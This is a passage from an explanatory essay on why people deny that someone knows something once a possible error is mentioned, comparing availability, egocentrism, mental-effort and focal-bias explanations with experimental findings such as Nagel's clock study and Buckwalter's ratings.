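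One way to reduce this neglect is to ask people what they don't know. In 2017 Daniel Walters, Philip Fernbach and colleagues had participants list missing information before they stated their confidence in an answer. Someone judging which of two cities has more people might write that they didn't know whether the suburbs count. Listing the unknowns reduced overconfidence substantially, and by more than considering the alternative answer did. It lowered confidence only on subjects where people had been overconfident. Lowering it on every subject would have made calibration worse where people were already well calibrated or too cautious.

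One popular remedy for this neglect is the *premortem*, devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. In 2010, Klein, Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins compared it with other ways of criticising a plan, such as listing its disadvantages, and found that it reduced people's confidence in the plan the most. They measured confidence, so the result doesn't show that premortems lead to better plans or that the lower confidence was more accurate.

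Most of these experiments took place in a single session, with the prompt given just before the judgement. An experimenter who asks for a reason against an answer already knows that the person can find one. Someone drawing up a fault tree for a new reactor doesn't know whether there are missing causes they could find, and the mechanics' results suggest that experience of past failures only partly helps with this.

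## Why do people deny knowledge once a possible error is mentioned?

People tend to give too little weight to possibilities that nobody mentions. Philosophers who study knowledge have been more interested in the reverse, when people seem to give too much weight to an unlikely possibility once someone mentions it. Nagel and Smith (2016), in *The Psychological Context of Contextualism*, discuss an example by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. A man parked his car in a lot an hour ago and correctly remembers where. It seems natural to say that he knows where his car is. But thieves take many cars every day, and they could have taken his in the past hour. Once someone points this out, it seems natural to say that he doesn't know, although nothing has changed for him or the car.

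Contextualists think both answers can be right, because how much evidence the word "know" requires depends on the conversation in which someone uses it. Mentioning theft raises the standard, so "Smith knows" can be true before the remark and false after it.

Their opponents, the invariantists, hold that the standard stays the same and that one of the answers must be wrong. Most think Smith knows all along where his car is. They have to explain why people so readily withdraw the claim, and several have looked to psychology for the answer.

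### Does the error seem likelier than it is?

John Hawthorne in 2004 and Timothy Williamson in 2005 suggested that the availability heuristic explains these denials. A theft is easy to imagine once someone has described it, so it seems more likely than it is. People then think Smith could easily be wrong, so they mistakenly deny that he knows. This explanation relies on ease of retrieval, if retrieval includes imagining events as well as remembering them.

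The philosopher Jennifer Nagel argued against the availability explanation in *Knowledge ascriptions and the psychological consequences of thinking about error* (2010), and Nagel and Smith later set out several objections. One is that the heuristic can also make an event seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues found that imagining a disease raised people's estimates of their chance of catching it if it was easy to imagine, but lowered them if it was hard to imagine. Car theft is easy to imagine, but a mule disguised as a zebra, another of philosophers' examples, may not be. Nagel and Smith also cite research suggesting that repeated exposure makes an event seem likelier, while a single mention can do the opposite. Finally, the bias is supposed to shrink when people know about it or expect to defend their answers, yet philosophers who have read about it still feel inclined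 to deny knowledge in these cases.

The point about warnings is weaker than it looks, since a warning barely improved people's estimates of causes of death. The fault-tree experiments also suggest that naming a possibility can raise its estimated share whether or not it is easy to imagine. Hawthorne and Williamson could therefore drop the appeal to ease and say that the error seems too likely because the remark adds accessible content, a theft that people would otherwise not have considered.

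A harder objection to answer is that the explanation doesn't say why a higher estimate of error should make people deny knowledge. Perhaps they do so when the chance of error passes some threshold. Suppose that the real chance of a theft in the past hour is one in 100,000. If people exaggerated it as much as they exaggerated deaths from botulism, they would put it at about one in 500. Someone who accepts a 1 per cent chance of error would still say that Smith knows, so the explanation works only if people's threshold is stricter, such as one in 1,000. But most people are also reluctant to say that the holder of a lottery ticket *knows* it will lose, even when the odds against winning are millions to one, which suggests that they aren't applying a simple threshold.

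### Projecting a worry onto someone else

Nagel's alternative starts from *epistemic egocentrism*, the tendency to treat what is in one's own mind as if it were in other people's. Someone who has just thought about car theft finds it hard to imagine Smith not thinking about it. A person worried about theft would look out of the window before saying where the car was. Smith hasn't looked, so the judgement seems too hasty to count as knowledge. On this account, people misjudge Smith's state of mind, not the odds of theft. The error comes from the content that is accessible to them, regardless of how easily it came to mind.

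If people think that Smith's belief is hasty, they should also think it unjustified. Nagel reports an experiment bearing on this in *Mindreading in Gettier Cases and Skeptical Pressure Cases* (2012). 222 Canadian undergraduates read several stories, including one of three versions of a story about Wanda, who glances at a station clock and correctly concludes that it is 4:15. One version contained only this. Another added that the clock was working but that Wanda could not have told if it had stopped. In the third, the clock had been stuck at 4:15 for two days, and Wanda was right by luck.

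| Version | Said that Wanda knows the time | Rated her belief at least somewhat justified |
|---|---|---|
| Working clock | 86% | 94% |
| Working clock, stopping mentioned | 42% | 86% |
| Stopped clock | 44% | 94% |

Mentioning the error halved the proportion of students who said that Wanda knew, but most still thought her belief was justified. Across eight such stories, an average of 72 per cent ascribed knowledge in the plain versions and 40 per cent when the story mentioned an error that had not happened. Nagel and Smith accept that this is a problem for the egocentric account.

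Nagel also uses these stories to argue against the idea that mentioning an error makes it seem more likely. A clock that has stopped should seem much riskier to trust than one that merely might have, yet students were about equally willing to credit Wanda with knowledge. The stories also involved errors with very different odds, such as mistaking a lifelike statue for a deer or one identical twin for the other. This argument isn't decisive, because people could deny knowledge for different reasons in the two versions, such as thinking Wanda was lucky in one and careless in the other.

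In 2011 Nagel proposed another explanation, based on mental effort. People make routine judgements quickly, but considering a possibility and ruling it out takes slow, deliberate thought. Someone considering theft would need more evidence before deciding where the car was, and judges Smith by that higher standard. On this account, people don't assume that Smith shares the worry, so they can still see his belief as perfectly reasonable for him. Nagel and Smith think this is a better approach. Nagel was still developing the contrast between intuitive and reflective thinking in the 2023 Locke Lectures, which 3:16 AM's *Why Jennifer Nagel's Knowledge Is Relevant For Educational Thinking* discusses.

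If the effort explanation is right, people's doubt should last only as long as they keep the theft in mind. Researchers could test the explanation by giving people a second task, such as reciting the alphabet backwards. The task makes deliberate thought difficult, so they should be more willing to say that Smith knows.

### What is in focus

Mikkel Gerken set out his explanation in *Epistemic focal bias* (2013) and developed it in the 2017 book *On Folk Epistemology*. It rests on two principles, both quoted in *Knowledge Judgements and Cognitive Psychology*. The first is that people normally treat an alternative as relevant to whether someone knows something if the alternative is salient to them. The second is that they normally stop at the first apparently good reason for a judgement, having considered only part of their evidence. A person who hears about car theft therefore treats it as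 something Smith must rule out, notices that he hasn't, and concludes that he doesn't know. The person still has the familiar reasons for trusting Smith's memory but isn't attending to them. This explanation doesn't require the person to misjudge a probability or misread Smith's mind.

In a summary on OUPblog, Gerken describes two versions of a story in which Kim believes that a glass contains water. The second version mentions that the glass might contain gin. Gerken thinks that Kim knows it is water in both versions, and that Kim seems not to know in the second only because of a bias.

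Gerken thinks that the same narrow attention can make people too generous in attributing knowledge. Suppose a witness saw a tall thief but couldn't make out a face. Asked whether the witness knows that it was Tom *rather than* his very short brother, people may say yes, because they consider only the brother, who is easy to rule out, and overlook every other tall man in town. This counts in the theory's favour, because the explanation that people overestimate the odds of error covers only the cases where they are too strict.

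But the first principle nearly restates the finding that people take an alternative seriously once someone draws attention to it. Nagel and Smith add that Gerken still has to say which alternatives really are relevant. Without that, an invariantist can't show that people were wrong to worry about theft.

| Explanation | Influence it uses | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Ease of retrieval | The more easily people imagine the error, the likelier it seems and the less they ascribe knowledge |
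| Egocentrism | Accessible content, projected onto someone else | People who think that Smith shares the worry are less willing to say he knows |
| Mental effort | Accessible content, which prompts slower thought | People withhold knowledge but still call the belief justified |
| Focal bias | Accessible content | People may withhold knowledge even if they think the error very unlikely |

None of the four uses processing fluency.

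### From the bank to the furniture store

The first experiments suggested that mentioning a possible error doesn't make people deny knowledge. They used a story by the contextualist Keith DeRose about a couple who stop at a bank on a Friday to deposit their pay and find long queues. The husband says he knows the bank will be open the next day, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks before. In one version his wife points out that banks sometimes change their hours. In 2010 three groups of researchers, including the philosopher Wesley Buckwalter, found that people were as willing to say he knew when the story mentioned this possibility as when it didn't.

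Jonathan Schaffer and Joshua Knobe replied that a bare mention may not make a possibility salient, especially a strange or improbable one. In a 2012 study, they used a personal anecdote to raise the possibility that the bank had changed its hours. People then became less inclined to ascribe knowledge, even though the speaker in the story was just as confident as before. DeRose objected that some of the early studies had asked people whether the husband knew, instead of whether what he said was true. Buckwalter's later experiment met this objection by asking participants to rate the truth of "I know that the bank will be open." They rated it as less true when the story had mentioned a possible error, even though they were to assume that the bank really did open on Saturday.

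The anecdote's effect fits the availability explanation, since a vivid story is easier to imagine than a dry remark. It fits the focal-bias explanation equally well, because a vivid story also holds attention.

In *Salience and Epistemic Egocentrism* (2014), Alexander, Gonnerman and Waterman tested Nagel's egocentric account in four online studies. In the first, 40 people read that John is looking at a bright red table under normal lighting and believes that it is red. Half also read that a white table under red light would look the same to him and that he hasn't checked the lighting. Average agreement that John knows the table is red, on a six-point scale, was 3.78 in this group and 5.50 in the other. The difference was very large (*d* = 1.36), but each group had only about 20 people, so the exact figure is unreliable.

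If people project their own worry onto John, it shouldn't matter whether he has it. A study with 187 people therefore varied whether the narrator or John's companion Mary brought up the lighting, and whether John thought about it. Average agreement was between 3.5 and 3.9 in all four versions, with no significant differences. Nagel and Smith count this in favour of egocentrism, but most of the other explanations predict it too, since they depend on what the reader has in mind, and the reader had heard about the lighting in every version. The averages were also about 0.3 points lower when Mary told John about the lighting, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, which a study of this size would usually fail to detect.

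In a more specific test, 93 people judged whether John knew and whether he was considering the possibility of a red spotlight. People who thought he was considering it were slightly less willing to say he knew (*r* = −0.21), so this belief accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in answers about his knowledge. Alexander and colleagues suggest that projection may be largely unconscious, in which case people couldn't report it accurately. That is possible, but it would make the account very hard to test by asking people.

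The last study divided 126 people by how much they enjoy difficult thinking. People who enjoy it more are less prone to some other biases, so they might be expected to project less. The gap between the plain and the detailed story was 1.3 points for those who enjoyed it most and 1.6 for those who enjoyed it least, and the difference between these gaps was not statistically significant. Alexander and colleagues conclude that motivation doesn't reduce projection. It is at least as reasonable to conclude that projection isn't the main cause of the gap, but the groups of 15 to 27 people were too small to settle the question.

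### Do readers doubt the story?

All these explanations assume that mentioning the error leaves everything else in the story as it was. Buckwalter (2019), in *Error possibility, contextualism, and bias*, checked this by asking people to rate five statements about the table (99 people), a similar story about a diamond necklace that might be a fake (201 people) and the story of Wanda's clock (203 people). These are the average ratings on a seven-point scale, with the plain version first and the version that mentions an error second:

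| Statement | Table | Diamond | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is true | 5.98, 5.00 | 5.08, 4.22 | 6.29, 6.38 |
| The person believes it | 6.59, 5.70 | 6.17, 6.11 | 5.98, 6.41 |
| The person has good evidence | 6.12, 4.40 | 5.15, 4.26 | 6.14, 5.66 |
| The person should check | 3.06, 4.94 | 5.28, 5.65 | 3.02, 4.24 |
| The person knows it | 5.96, 3.88 | 4.44, 3.70 | 5.87, 5.34 |

Mentioning the error lowered ratings of knowledge in all three cases, by a lot for the table (*d* = 1.47) and much less for the diamond (0.43) and the clock (0.41). But the average ratings for the table and diamond were close to the neutral 4, and people still tended to agree that Wanda knew the time, so "denying knowledge" is too strong a description of what most people do. Nagel's lower figure of 42 per cent for Wanda's story is the share of students who saw her as knowing the time instead of merely believing it.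 That contrast may have pushed hesitant people towards "believing".

The ratings of evidence also fell in all three stories. The other four ratings together accounted for the whole effect on knowledge in a mediation analysis. Buckwalter concludes that a shifting standard is not needed, since anyone who thinks John has weaker evidence should be less willing to say he knows. But the same people rated all five statements, and someone who has decided that John doesn't know may mark down his evidence to match. A contextualist could reply that the standard for "good evidence" rises along with the standard for "know". Buckwalter accepts that some versions of contextualism predict the same results, and argues only that the results give no reason to prefer contextualism.

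The ratings of truth are more surprising, because people were less sure that the table was red after reading about red spotlights, even though the table is red and the lighting normal in both versions of the furniture story. Egocentrism can't explain this, because it concerns what people think is in John's mind. An inflated estimate of error could explain it, but not why people also became less sure of what John believed. Buckwalter suspects that the wording is responsible. A narrator who mentions that John "has not checked" the lights seems to be hinting that something is wrong with them, much as people take a second survey question as a request for something new. If so, the effect may come partly from how people read stories and have little to do with knowledge.

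Alexander Dinges defends a version of the probability explanation in *Knowledge and availability* (2018) and *Knowledge, Stakes and Error* (2019). On this view, people deciding whether John knows estimate how probable it is, given his evidence, that the table is red, and thinking about an error lowers their estimate. It should then make no difference whether John has thought of the error himself, which agrees with the study of 187 people. Dinges's explanation also predicts the drop in ratings of evidence, and it fits the drop in ratings of truth for the table and diamond.

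These experiments mostly involved English speakers recruited online or Canadian students. In *Knowledge, certainty, and skepticism* (2018), Waterman, Gonnerman and colleagues extended the work to other cultures. They concluded that mentioning a possible error may influence judgements of knowledge everywhere, but that the size of the effect can differ between cultures. In a separate cross-cultural project (2019), David Rose, Edouard Machery and others tested whether it matters how much the person in the story stands to lose by being wrong, and mostly found no effect. Philosophers often treat this factor together with mentioned errors, though the two are different.

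Separate groups also read the different versions in the experiments on the clock, the table and the diamond, so no participant could take back an earlier claim, which people seem to do with Smith's car. In 2021 Dinges and Julia Zakkou introduced a design closer to that situation, in which people judge whether a speaker should stand by an earlier claim to know something. They used it to study the effect of stakes, but it would also work for studying the effect of mentioning a possible error.

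None of the experiments described here asked people how likely the error was, or measured how easily they could imagine it. The ratings of truth and evidence come closest, but a person can think that John's evidence is poor without having a particular probability in mind. The claim that most distinguishes the availability explanation from its rivals therefore remains untested. Asking one group for the probability of error before they judge whether John knows, and another group afterwards, would show whether the two judgements change together.

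Researchers would need a few-versus-many task to test whether *ease* matters. Some people would list two ways in which Smith's car could have left the lot and others ten, and everyone would then say whether he knows where it is. If ease drives the effect, people who struggled to find ten should be more willing to say that he knows. The most favourable corrected estimate for such tasks suggests that the difference would be about a third of a standard deviation. Ease might therefore explain effects as small as those in the diamond and clock cases, but it could hardly explain one as large as that in the red table case.
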